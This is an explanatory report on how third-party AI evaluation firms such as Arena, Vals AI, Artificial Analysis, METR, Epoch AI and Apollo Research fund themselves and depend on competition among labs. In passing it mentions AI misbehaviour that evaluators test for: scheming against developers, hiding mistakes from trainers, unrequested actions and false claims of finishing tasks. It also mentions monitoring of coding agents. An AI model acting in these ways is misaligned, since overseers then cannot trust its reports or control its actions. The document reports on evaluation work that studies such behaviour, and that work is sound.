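# How third-party AI evaluation companies earn money, and why they depend on competition among model developers

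## Evaluation firms, what they sell and who buys

AI evaluation means finding out what an AI model can do and where it fails. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are known as frontier developers or labs, and they do much of this work themselves. Outside organisations also write and run tests and publish rankings, and they have recently begun to inspect the labs' safety practices. The industry is young, and Arena, the firm behind the best-known ranking, started in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley and launched its first paid product only in September 2025. Much of the industry's income comes from the labs whose models it evaluates.

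Arena lets labs test models before releasing them, under a published policy titled *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Visitors to its site type a question, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena gives the unreleased model an anonymous label and collects votes until its rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more, unless the lab withdraws the model first. Arena then gives the lab the results in private and takes the model off the site. The lab may test several variants this way before it picks one. After the release, Arena lists the model on its public leaderboard and marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. The lab can no longer withdraw the model at this stage, because Arena will not pause or stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

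Some of the anonymous labels became famous. According to Wikiwand's *Arena (AI platform)*, OpenAI's GPT-5 ran as "summit" and Google DeepMind's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as "Nano Banana". Both tests took place before Arena had a commercial product, so they were not paid tests. Arena, then called LMArena, announced that product in *AI Evaluations*. The product offers labs and businesses detailed results on a promised schedule and covers unreleased models. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, says the price rises with the number of battles, votes and prompts a test uses. Arena's customers can now include labs whose models appear in its public ranking.

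### Benchmarks, evaluations and audits

People use these three words loosely, but a customer who buys one of them does not get the others.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare different models' scores. For example, the evaluation company Vals AI built Public Benefits Bench with Code for America and the Center for Civic Futures to test how well models answer the questions people have when they apply for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. Because the tasks are fixed, a model can score well from memory once the questions get into the text that labs train on. Vals AI keeps its test sets private for this reason, according to *About Vals*.

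Evaluation is the broader term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses AI systems or the organisations that run them. Running a model on Public Benefits Bench is an evaluation, and so is a round of voting on Arena, which has no fixed tasks or answer key because visitors ask their own questions and decide which answers are good. Much evaluation needs no human judge. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in July 2026, gives guidance on tests that score each item by a repeatable method, often using a second language model as the marker.

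An audit is an outside check of a company's claims and practices against a stated standard. The auditor examines records, staff and procedures as well as models, and usually needs non-public information. A clear current example is the voluntary accord on controls for frontier models that President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that each company is to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether its controls, monitoring and detection mechanisms operate as intended. The auditor may well run a benchmark, but a high score would not be enough, because the auditor has to decide whether the company would notice a dangerous model and act on it.

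Brundage and colleagues also distinguish verification, which means confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power a lab used to train a model. In their account, a frontier audit includes both verification and evaluation. That makes it the most demanding product on the market and the one that requires the most cooperation from the lab.

### Five kinds of supplier

A third-party evaluator here means an organisation that tests AI models it did not build and does not sell. Five kinds of organisation sell or publish tests, but not all of them meet this definition.

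Arena is the leading crowd-vote ranking. Its leaderboard turns individual votes into one number per model, using a method similar to the Elo system in chess. In an Elo system, if model A has rating a and model B has rating b, A's expected share of the votes is 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)). A lead of 100 points gives A about 64% of the votes. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model would change nothing. An Arena score is therefore meaningful only relative to other models' scores. A lone model could not have a score, though a lab could still match a new version against its own last release. Arena still seems to have some direct competition. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported in June that no direct competitor was left after a similar site, Yupp, shut down in March, but Design Arena, which launched in July 2025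 and ranks models on design work, sells labs private evaluations and launch-day benchmarking, according to Sacra's *Design Arena*.

Vals AI and Artificial Analysis write and run their own benchmarks. Vals concentrates on professional work, with tasks in law, banking, engineering and medicine that it develops with institutions in each field. In *Series A*, Vals co-founder Krishnan (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the labs that have cited its results in model cards, the documents that labs publish about new models. Artificial Analysis has a broader scope. It compares models on quality, speed and price, and also measures the cloud services that host them.

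In Latent Space's interview *Artificial Analysis* (2026), the company's founders said they could not simply copy the scores that labs report because each lab prompted its models differently. By co-founder Micah Hill-Smith's account, Google built a special set of worked examples so that Gemini 1.0 Ultra would beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Artificial Analysis therefore runs every model itself, in the same way. It also repeats the runs, because a reasoning model's score on the same short test can vary considerably. It aims for a margin of no more than one point either way, at 95% confidence, on its combined Intelligence Index. Much of what such a firm offers is this routine testing. Any lab could do it for its own models, but outsiders would not believe the results if a lab tested everyone's.

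Safety evaluators assess what a model could do if someone misused it or its developer lost control of it. METR, a nonprofit, measures how much AI agents can do on a computer without help and, more recently, whether they might take actions that no human intended. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, lists METR and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, as typical third-party evaluation organisations. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, tests snapshots of unreleased models and asks for versions without safety filters to see what the models would do if someone bypassed the safeguards. METR relies mainly on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models, while SecureBio asks some for-profit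 firms to cover the cost of an assessment.

Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor sell training data. After a model has learned from a large body of text, labs refine it with examples and judgements from people, and these companies supply the people. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* describes how Scale AI pays a managed workforce by the task and Mercor hires out doctors, lawyers and PhDs to grade model answers. The companies also publish benchmarks, and Surge's cover writing and business tasks. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* argues that public benchmarks help Surge and Mercor sell data and other services.

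Data sellers are technically third parties, since they neither build nor sell the models, but they are a borderline case because they sell data used to train them. If a company's graders prefer a certain style of answer, a lab that trains on their judgements teaches its model that style, and the same company's benchmark may then reward it. A benchmark that exposes a model's weakness also advertises the data that would fix it.

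Arena is closer to the line between evaluators and data sellers than its reputation as a referee suggests. When it tests labs' unreleased models, it shares conversation data with the labs, expressly to help them improve those models. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told an interviewer that it competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI. It counts as a third-party evaluator here because its business depends on its public ranking, but someone who gave more weight to the data could reasonably classify it as a data seller.

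Braintrust and LangSmith make testing software. A company that builds a customer-service assistant, for example, uses their tools to check that a change has not broken something that worked before. Sacra's *Vals AI's Institutional Benchmark Moat* notes that such tools lack specialist tasks of their own and the standing of an outside institution. The customer picks the questions, runs the test and reads the result, so no third party does the evaluation. The labs are moving into this business too. OpenAI lets developers run evaluations through its own service, and Google sells evaluation tools to business customers. Vals AI also offers a tool of this kind, which turns any GitHub repository into a custom coding benchmark. Software makers matter to the economics mainly as a substitute, because a customer who can test a model cheaply in-house has less reason to pay Vals.

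### Who pays, and for what

Labs are the most visible buyers. OpenAI, Google and xAI all work with Arena, and each new model gives them a reason to test again. Businesses also buy evaluations, because they have to choose a model and cannot easily judge one. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI model to what economists call a credence good, a product whose quality buyers cannot directly assess, so they have to rely on a score instead. Some businesses subscribe to reports, such as one from Artificial Analysis on whether to pay for a model per request, have someone else manage it or lease the chips. Others order private evaluations, whose results go to the customer instead of a public ranking.

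Governments buy expertise they lack. Vals AI has supported the US Department of Commerce and markets a separate service to public bodies, and METR has a small contract with the European AI Office. Unlike the other buyers, donors pay for tests whose results go mostly to other people.

A buyer can have several reasons to pay for an evaluation. Evaluators have no standard terms for these reasons, so the three terms below, which sort payments by motive, are this reference's own.

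Comparative demand comes from customers who pay to learn, or to show, how a model compares with its rivals. Artificial Analysis (2025) has sold a service called "AI Launch Support", which provides performance figures, brand assets and independent validation to companies releasing a model. These companies want material for their launch announcements. Model buyers also create this demand, for example when a bank pays to have three models tested before it signs a contract for one of them.

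Diagnostic demand comes from developers who pay to find faults in their own models. A lab might send a checkpoint, a saved version of a model still in training, to an outside tester who knows far more about virology than its own staff, and ask for a list of things to fix. Such tests, like SecureBio's tests of models without their filters, would be useful to a lab even if it had no competitors.

Assurance demand comes from companies that buy evaluations because a law requires outside proof, or because a customer or an insurer wants it. The most recent example is an agreement by labs to hire external safety auditors by the end of December, which Stan (2026) reported on 6 December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. California does not require AI companies to be audited, but under a law signed in September 2026 an audit can help reduce a company's liability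 for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A company that buys an audit for that reason may not be interested in the findings.

Real purchases mix these motives. A lab that tests four variants of a model on Arena before release pays once for both diagnostic information (which variant people dislike) and comparative information (which variant would rank highest against Google's latest model). Sellers and buyers also explain the demand differently. LMArena's funding announcement (2026) attributed the surge in demand to intense competition between labs. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the labs' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, gives reasons other than competition for using outside assessors, including confirming safety claims, adding independence of method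 and filling gaps in expertise. Both organizations have an interest in the explanation they give, and they are describing somewhat different products, since Arena mostly measures what users like and the Forum was writing about safety.

The difference matters because training a frontier model is expensive, and the field of about six serious competitors could shrink to two, or one. If only one lab remained, it would have no ranking to top on launch day and businesses would have no choice of supplier to make, but its model would still have faults, and a regulator might still want proof that somebody had looked for them. How much income an evaluator would lose depends on how its revenue divides among the three motives today, which the totals announced by firms such as Arena do not show.

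## Free public rankings and paid private tests

Arena is free for visitors, even when they use models that normally need a subscription. It earns money from labs and businesses, which pay to learn what visitors' votes show about a model. Design Arena, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis run similar businesses. Each becomes known by publishing free results and charges for private work. These companies charge in different ways, so some of their revenue figures are much less reliable than others.

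### From a vote to an invoice

Arena's visitors bring their own requests, such as for a cover letter or a small program, and the votes behind its ranking record which answers they prefer. A lab can't easily collect these comparisons itself. OpenAI knows a great deal about how people use ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's users don't see Google's answer next to ChatGPT's.

The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models. A lab that expects journalists and customers to look at its rank has a reason to find out that rank before the launch, and Arena already has the voters to test it. Arena's paid product, AI Evaluations, also includes a representative sample of the feedback, so the lab can check the detailed results. The promised delivery date may matter as much as the results, because without one a test takes as long as the votes take to arrive,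 which is a problem for a lab that has already planned its launch.

A lab that pays for a test is in effect buying visitors' attention, and Arena's own rules limit how much of it Arena can sell. Every battle must include at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only. So at most 80% of battles can involve an unreleased model, and each of those involves just one. When the paid product launched, Arena was collecting about 2 million votes a month, so at most 1.6 million could go to unreleased models. That would cover 1,600 tests a month at the minimum of 1,000 votes each. The real capacity was much smaller, because most tests need more votes and visitors spread theirs over text, code, images and other categories. This limit helps explain why Arena keeps spending money on visitors who never pay, since more visitors mean more tests to sell.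 By Sacra's count, monthly visitors doubled from 5 million in January 2026 to 10 million in June.

The description of Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, an interview with Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, calls the public leaderboard "a charity". Developers can't pay to put a model on it or take one off. "Charity" seems too generous a word to me, because the free site produces the judgements Arena sells. If Arena closed it to save money, it would lose the voters who make those judgements, and labs would lose most of their reason to care how those voters judge a new model.

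Arena could eventually lose business by sharing conversation data with labs. Sacra warns that labs could train an automated judge on Arena's prompts and use it to predict how visitors would vote, without paying for the votes. The judge would become less accurate as models and tastes changed, so labs would probably still want new votes from time to time, but they might want far fewer.

### What a run rate measures

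Arena incorporated in April 2025 and raised $100 million the next month, before it had sold anything. It launched its paid product in September. In January 2026, LMArena announced that its annualized run rate had passed $30 million in December and that it had raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Angelopoulos's *$100M in eight months* reports that the run rate crossed $100 million in June. On 8 October, Arena announced a third round, led by Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, that raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*).

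Press coverage often calls the $100 million "ARR", or annual recurring revenue. In the software business, this means what customers have committed to pay under subscriptions that run for a year or renew by default. A firm whose subscribers pay it $1 million this month can expect about $12 million over a year, minus cancellations. Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that Arena doesn't work this way, The Next Web reported. Its customers pay for the votes and prompts they use, so a lab that has just finished a large round of testing can pay nothing the next month without canceling anything.

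Suppose an evaluator charges by use, and three labs happen to prepare big releases in the same May. The evaluator bills $8.4 million that month. Twelve times that is $100.8 million, so it can truthfully announce a run rate of $100 million. If the labs test less in the other eleven months and it bills $4 million in each, its revenue for the year is 8.4 + 11 × 4 = $52.4 million, about half the announced figure. A software firm with 1,000 customers on yearly contracts at $8,400 a month would also bill $8.4 million in May, but it would already hold contracts for most of the following months.

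Arena's actual monthly revenue may be much less uneven than that. A run rate can also understate the next year's revenue, because a fast-growing firm will earn more than twelve times its latest month. Arena's two announced figures correspond to about $2.5 million a month in December and $8.3 million a month around June. If monthly revenue rose by a constant percentage in between, it grew about 22% a month, and Arena took in roughly $32 million in the first half of 2026. If monthly revenue then stayed level, the whole year would come to about $82 million. If it kept growing at the same pace, the total would be well over $100 million, and if the spring was a peak, the total would be well below $82 million. Arena did not say in either announcement how many weeks or months it had extrapolated from.

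People close to Arena have confused its annualized run rate with other measures of revenue. Latent Space converted the $30 million run rate into "$2.5m MRR", or monthly recurring revenue. The division is right, but "recurring" is the wrong word because Arena bills by use. Felicis, which co-led the January round, wrote that Arena was on track to exceed $25 million in revenue by the end of the year. Felicis very probably meant the run rate, because sales began only in September. If December was the best month so far, at around $2.5 million, four months of sales could have brought in at most about $10 million.

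The announcement of the October round gave no newer number. Arena wrote that it had passed $100 million in annualized revenue, according to StartupCafe's *„Unicornul” Arena, co-fondat de românul Ion Stoica, atrage 200 milioane dolari finanțare* (2026), a Romanian report that quotes the text. That could mean a run rate of $101 million or $200 million. Companies usually advertise a higher figure when they have one, so I lean towards slower growth over the summer, but this is weak evidence. Either way, investors were paying for future growth, since the January valuation was about 57 times the run rate and the October valuation was about 31 times the June figure.

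### Design Arena

Design Arena does for websites, logos, slides and video what Arena does for text. It launched in July 2025 with eight models and about 3,000 users, began approaching businesses in September, and signed its first large lab contract soon afterwards. Sacra estimates that it had reached $60 million in annualized revenue by July 2026. The figure does not come from the company, and it is a run rate, so everything in the example above applies to it too.

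Design Arena gives a user's description, such as one of a landing page for a bakery, to four models and asks the user to choose between the results in pairs until all four are ranked. The ranking shows which result the user prefers in each of the six possible pairs, so four generations yield up to six comparisons, whereas Arena generates two answers for each comparison. The comparisons within a session are not independent, since someone who dislikes pastel colours will mark down every pastel page, but the method still gets more information from each expensive generation. Design Arena treats a model's rating as reliable after about 200 comparisons, compared with at least 1,000 votes at Arena.

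Labs pay Design Arena for private evaluations, launch-day benchmarking, analysis of where a model falls short, and licences to its preference data. Sacra thinks the data licences and private contracts have the highest margins, because Design Arena can sell data it has already collected without running many more models for free users. A lab could also use the preference data to train a model to produce more of what people prefer, so Design Arena is at least partly a seller of training data as well as an evaluator.

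The company has about ten employees, so its annualized revenue would be about $6 million per employee. Yet in August 2026 it announced a seed round of only $7.9 million, which it would earn in under seven weeks at $5 million a month. The founders may have mainly wanted the investors' connections, the bills for running models may take most of the income, or the $60 million may be extrapolated from an unusually good month. I can't tell from outside which of these is true, but if a firm this small earns anywhere near $60 million a year, labs will pay a lot for judgements of taste, which they find hard to automate.

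### Exams with secret questions

Vals AI uses private test sets that it writes with specialists, rather than relying on a crowd. Its published scores attract press coverage, which brings in banks, hospitals and labs that pay for private testing. Sacra's *Vals AI* describes the public benchmarks as a way to win customers' trust, not as a direct source of revenue.

Vals's private product lets customers build their own tests. A bank might upload 200 scanned mortgage documents, attach to each a set of checks on what a correct answer must contain, and run three models on them. A language model does most of the grading, and Vals passes doubtful cases to human reviewers. The bank can also generate the answers on its own systems and use Vals only to grade them. Vals publishes no price list and negotiates each contract, usually as a subscription for platform access plus a charge for the volume of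 testing. The subscription revenue is recurring in a way that Arena's revenue isn't, but Vals hasn't disclosed what share of its income this is.

Vals's business partly resembles that of the College Board, the American organisation behind the SAT. The College Board writes questions with subject specialists, keeps them secret until the exam, and charges the candidates, and universities accept the results because the candidates did not mark themselves. Labs are roughly in the candidates' position, since they can pay Vals to test their models and like to show good results to others. But Vals puts models on its public benchmarks whether or not anybody has paid, and a bank choosing a model may pay as well, as if a university shared the cost of the exam. Vals also has more difficulty keeping its questions secret. Students leave the exam with only what they remember, but Vals has to send its questions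 to models that often run on the lab's own servers, so it depends on the lab not to keep them.

In August 2026 Vals raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million, in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that has also invested in Arena. It had previously raised only $5 million, in April 2024. Krishnan wrote that revenue had grown "8x compared with all of 2025" and that the number of customers had doubled. He gave no dollar amount, and he may have been comparing a few months of 2026, or a run rate, with the whole of 2025. If the two figures cover the same period, the average customer now pays about four times as much as before. That would fit with customers starting with one comparison of models and then adding more tests.

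Artificial Analysis is the only one of the four with a public price. A Pro seat costs $417 a month billed yearly, or $499 billed monthly, and includes data, tools for working with it, and industry reports. Organisations with 150 or more employees negotiate a price, which can also cover workshops, advice, forecasts of computing power supply, and custom benchmarks. These terms come from Artificial Analysis' *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, which also gives the firm's rule that providers can't pay for results, changes in method or a listing.

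At that price it takes about 200 Pro seats to earn $1 million a year, so the larger contracts presumably matter more. In a January 2026 interview with Latent Space, the founders said that businesses subscribe to data and reports, while companies that build AI pay for private benchmarking of what they have built. The firm had just over 20 people at the time, and Hill-Smith said the business was working out "pretty sustainably". Its subscriptions are the closest thing to recurring revenue in this market. They also depend less on model launches, because businesses need to know about prices and speeds even in months with few new models. Businesses would need the subscriptions much less if there were only one model to buy.

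### What the tests cost

Evaluators have to pay for the models they test. Arena pays many providers for access to their models, so part of the money it receives from labs goes back to labs as fees. It also pays for the computers that run image generation, video and agents, and it limits how much visitors can use the most expensive kinds. Latent Space reported that most of the $100 million from the first round would go toward running models for free users. The Information reported that some of the January money would help pay for computing power to run the models that Arena evaluates for customers such as OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft.

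Arena's users were having more than 60 million conversations a month in January. If the average conversation cost 2 cents in model fees and computing, the bill would be $1.2 million a month, about half of the $2.5 million a month that Arena was earning in December. At 5 cents it would be $3 million, and Arena would lose money even before paying salaries. These per-conversation costs are my guesses, but costs in this range would explain why a firm with a $30 million run rate needed $150 million from investors. The kind of conversation also matters, because a video costs far more to generate than a paragraph.

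Artificial Analysis has a different problem, because repeating its runs multiplies the bill. If a model's benchmark score has a standard deviation of s points between runs, the average of n runs has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × s / √n. With s = 2, the margin is about 4 points for a single run, and reducing it to 1 point takes 16 runs. Reducing it to half a point takes about 62. Each run costs the same, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the cost. In its early days, Artificial Analysis spent on the order of hundreds of dollars on all its benchmarking. George Cameron, its other founder, said in January that the cost had since gone up "a lot more than linearly", and that repeated runs were one of many reasons. The site shows the cost of a single run of the Intelligence Index on each model, so the firm's own bill is a good deal higher.

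Agents have made testing more expensive. An older benchmark question needs one reply, but Artificial Analysis also tests models on office work with spreadsheets, PDFs and slides, where the model can search the web, run code and take up to 100 turns on a task. At every turn the model has to read everything that came before. If each turn adds one page, a 100-turn task makes the model read 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 pages, while a single question makes it read one. Providers charge less for text that a model has already read, but this offsets only part of the cost. The founders pointed out that a model as good as GPT-4 had become 100 to 1,000 times cheaper to use than GPT-4 was at launch, while the best models doing long tasks cost more than ever. Evaluators mostly need to test the best models on long tasks, so they benefit little from the falling prices.

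Arena has moved the same way with Agent Mode, in which a model works through a job of many steps for a visitor. Over one seven-day period it recorded more than 160,000 such tasks and over 2 million tool uses, or 12 to 13 per task. An agent task costs more to run than an ordinary battle, which gives one vote, but it leaves a full record of whether the job succeeded, where the user had to correct the model, whether the model made up a tool's results, and whether it recovered after an error. By June Agent Mode was handling over 5 million turns a month and growing by about 10% a week.

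Paying people is the other large expense. Mercor's experts earn $50 to $100 an hour for evaluation work, according to Sacra's *Free user votes replace paid raters*. If a specialist needs six minutes to compare two long answers, 1,000 comparisons take 100 hours and cost $5,000 to $10,000. Arena gets 1,000 votes for free from people who wanted the answers anyway. But a visitor who votes on a legal answer may know no law, so a lab that wants to know whether the answer is correct will still need a lawyer.

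Vals AI has to pay for expertise because it must write the questions as well as judge the answers. Its benchmark on food assistance has 459 scenarios covering all 50 states, and experts checked the marking scheme. Assuming each scenario took four hours to write and check, the benchmark would cost about $92,000 to $184,000 at Mercor's rates, before running any models. Partner organisations may bear some of this cost. Evaluation firms also have to keep paying for new tests to maintain their position, because benchmarks go out of date. Krishnan wrote that models now master old benchmarks within months, and Hill-Smith said that even fairly small models would now get full marks on most of the tests Artificial Analysis used two years earlier.

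### Benchmarks from companies that sell training data

Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI already work with these same experts, and they can publish their benchmarks for free because the benchmarks advertise the data they sell. A company that publishes a set of legal tasks on which the leading models do badly shows the labs that it can find good lawyers and recognize good legal work. A single data contract can bring in many times what the benchmark cost to make.

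This is uncomfortable for firms that only do evaluation, because they are much smaller. The Next Web reported that Mercor's annualized revenue passed $1 billion earlier in 2026, and that the annualized revenue of Handshake, another company in the same business, rose from $550 million in January to nearly $1 billion in April. Sacra points out that companies that manage a workforce often count the money they pass on to contractors as revenue, which exaggerates these totals relative to Arena's. But even if Mercor kept only a tenth of its revenue, a $1 million benchmark would take 1% of that. The same benchmark would use up more than 2% of all the money Vals AI has raised.

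Labs also pay for evaluations and training data out of similar budgets, so a lab with a weak model has to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on measuring the weakness or on data to fix it. Scale AI can offer both, since it has its own benchmarks, testing software and a large workforce of experts. Vals can't match that range, and Sacra thinks Vals competes on its independence instead. Independence is an advantage only as long as buyers care who wrote the test. A lab that wants to improve its model may not care much, but a hospital choosing between models probably should.

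I don't think this makes the free benchmarks worthless. A data company that published an obviously bad test would embarrass itself in front of the researchers it wants as customers, and it has no stake in which lab comes first. It does have a stake in the test's subject and difficulty. It gains from tests that models fail in areas where it has experts to offer, and gains little from a test showing that models are already good enough. Vals and Arena also advertise with their free results, but they sell private tests, which a customer can want even for a model that is doing well.

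### Newer products and steadier income

All of these firms would like income that doesn't rise and fall with model launches. Arena's main attempt is model routing, in which software picks a model for each request, sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a better model. Arena has trained a router, called Max, on millions of votes showing which models people prefer for which kinds of request. Developers can also connect their own software to Arena through an API that can choose models by quality, cost or speed. Evaluation brings in money when a lab has something to test, while a router earns a little from each request in an application that people use every day.

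OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection, gives an idea of what a similar service could earn Arena. It takes 5% of what its customers spend on models and had annualized revenue of $50 million by March 2026, according to Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop*. If that fee were its only income, customers would be spending about $1 billion a year on models through it. Arena would need a large volume of traffic to earn as much. It would also, in a sense, be recommending models while ranking them in public and taking money from the labs that make them, which could make its neutrality harder to defend.

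Routing depends on competition even more directly than testing does. If one model were the best at every task and every price, there would be no need for routing. If a single lab sold both a cheap model and an expensive one, someone would still have to choose between them for each request, but the lab could easily do that itself.

Arena has also added an "Alignment Index", announced with its October funding. The index measures whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or claim to have finished a task when they haven't. In the preliminary ranking, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth. Arena presents the results as a contest, but a developer would want to know about these faults even if no other developer were ranked.

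Vals AI is trying to make its tests part of its customers' daily work. Vals Smith, its tool for making coding benchmarks, turns code changes that a company's programmers have already approved into tasks, with hidden tests to check the results. Anyone can start with 120 free credits. A company can use such a benchmark once to choose a model, but Vals also lets customers run their tests automatically whenever a programmer changes the software, and score answers as real users receive them. A customer who works this way pays every week, and would keep paying even if only one lab were left, because that lab's updates could still break the customer's software.

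## Safety evaluators funded by donations, contracts and free access

A bank that pays Vals AI to compare models wants to know which one reads mortgage documents best. It has little reason to pay for a test of whether a model could help someone make a virus, or whether it hides its mistakes from the engineers who train it, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Organisations that run such safety tests therefore rely on donations, public money and work for the labs. They also need a lab's permission, which donors cannot grant, to examine a model before its release.

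*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards (also called model cards) to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. The labs ran 68% of the evaluations themselves, about 353, which leaves about 166 for outside organisations, or just over two per card. The same outside organisations appeared in different labs' cards, and some labs funded organisations that helped evaluate them. A small set of foundations, companies and governments funded the evaluations, and the links between funders and evaluators were significantly more concentrated than they would be if funders picked evaluators at random.

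These percentages cover only what labs choose to report in their own system cards, so they leave out any paid test a lab prefers not to mention. They also count a quiz that took an afternoon the same as a month-long investigation. Evaluators and funders don't disclose everything either. But if the visible pattern is close to the real one, a handful of funders could change what outsiders test by changing their funding decisions.

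### METR: donations and free tokens

METR has the strictest rule against taking the labs' money. It turns down gifts from frontier AI companies and their employees, including gifts from other sources that those employees direct. This probably costs it a good deal in donations, because many lab employees hold valuable shares and some of them worry about AI safety. METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute also contributes.

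METR accepts free model use in the form of tokens, the units of text that labs bill for, and describes the amount as significant. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives prices that help estimate what this free use is worth. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs AI agents on a common set of tests, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, or a little under $2 each. Harder tests cost far more, and one run of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant, can cost $2,829 on a frontier model before any discount for text the model has already read. If a tester needed 16 runs to get a steady score, testing one model on one benchmark would cost about $45,000.

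METR and OpenAI classify free tokens differently. METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and mentions the tokens separately. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline it. The compensation can be direct payment or credits for using its models, so by OpenAI's definition free tokens are a form of compensation. METR's distinction still makes sense, because tokens can't cover rent or salaries, and if a lab withdrew them METR would have less computing but would stay in business. The tokens do, however, reduce the amount METR has to raise from donors.

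Refusing money hasn't ended arguments about METR's independence. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, point to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Funding rules can't fully answer an objection to personal ties. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the whole field has a similar problem, because the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with lab staff, and the two groups often think alike about which risks matter.

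### Epoch AI: grants, clients and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks progress in AI, takes grants and also works for the labs. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more since 2022, nearly all with amounts. The disclosed amounts total about $50 million. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave about $48 million of that, including a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch could survive losing any one lab as a client, but it would have to shrink quickly if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it.

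Epoch's client list leaves out engagements worth less than $30,000 and gives no prices. Epoch built the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 it audited the benchmark's data for OpenAI and worked on a tool that checks answers to its open problems. It evaluated models for xAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, and has also worked for the hedge fund Bridgewater, the European AI Office and METR. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that donors don't subsidise a lab's research, and it puts any profit into its public work. It prefers projects that it can publish with full editorial control.

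FrontierMath shows why those conditions matter. The benchmark consists of unpublished problems that professional mathematicians wrote for it, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch introduced it in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had funded it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed the funding at about the same time. Some of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was involved. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them.

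Tamay Besiroglu, then one of Epoch's leaders, replied in January 2025 that the contract had kept Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He acknowledged that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. Nobody showed that OpenAI had trained on the problems. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it that April. The lower score is poor evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had tested a different version in December and Epoch used a somewhat different set of problems.

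The dispute was partly about courtesy to the mathematicians, but the arrangement also had a commercial side. OpenAI paid for a test, could study most of the answers, and then announced a record on it. Any other lab that wanted to match the record had to take a test whose questions its rival already had. That evidently didn't deter Google DeepMind, whose "AI co-mathematician" Epoch evaluated on FrontierMath in 2026. Epoch now says it will disclose any research sponsorship and any data-access agreement with industry. Such disclosure would have prevented most of the anger in 2025, but it doesn't remove the advantage a lab gets from seeing the questions in advance.

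Epoch also invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It argues that gains on these stocks would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. The investments also give it a small financial interest in the success of an industry it measures.

### Apollo Research: from charity to company

Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It used to operate through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives donations on behalf of a project. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the owners' returns (Apollo Research, 2026). It said it was changing because more customers wanted its research and tests, and it expected to have trouble serving them at scale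 as a nonprofit.

The change raised the question of who owned research that donors had paid for. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property, and the new company bought it from the nonprofit at that price. The venture firm 50Y then led a seed round whose other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Philanthropy still pays for some of the research and governance.

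The investors' return has to come from a product. Apollo's first product monitors AI coding agents so that companies can see and control what their agents do. Apollo is starting with companies that lead in building or using agents and plans to sell more widely later. This could become the steadiest income of any safety evaluator because, as with Vals AI's automatic tests, customers need the product every day, regardless of how many labs there are.

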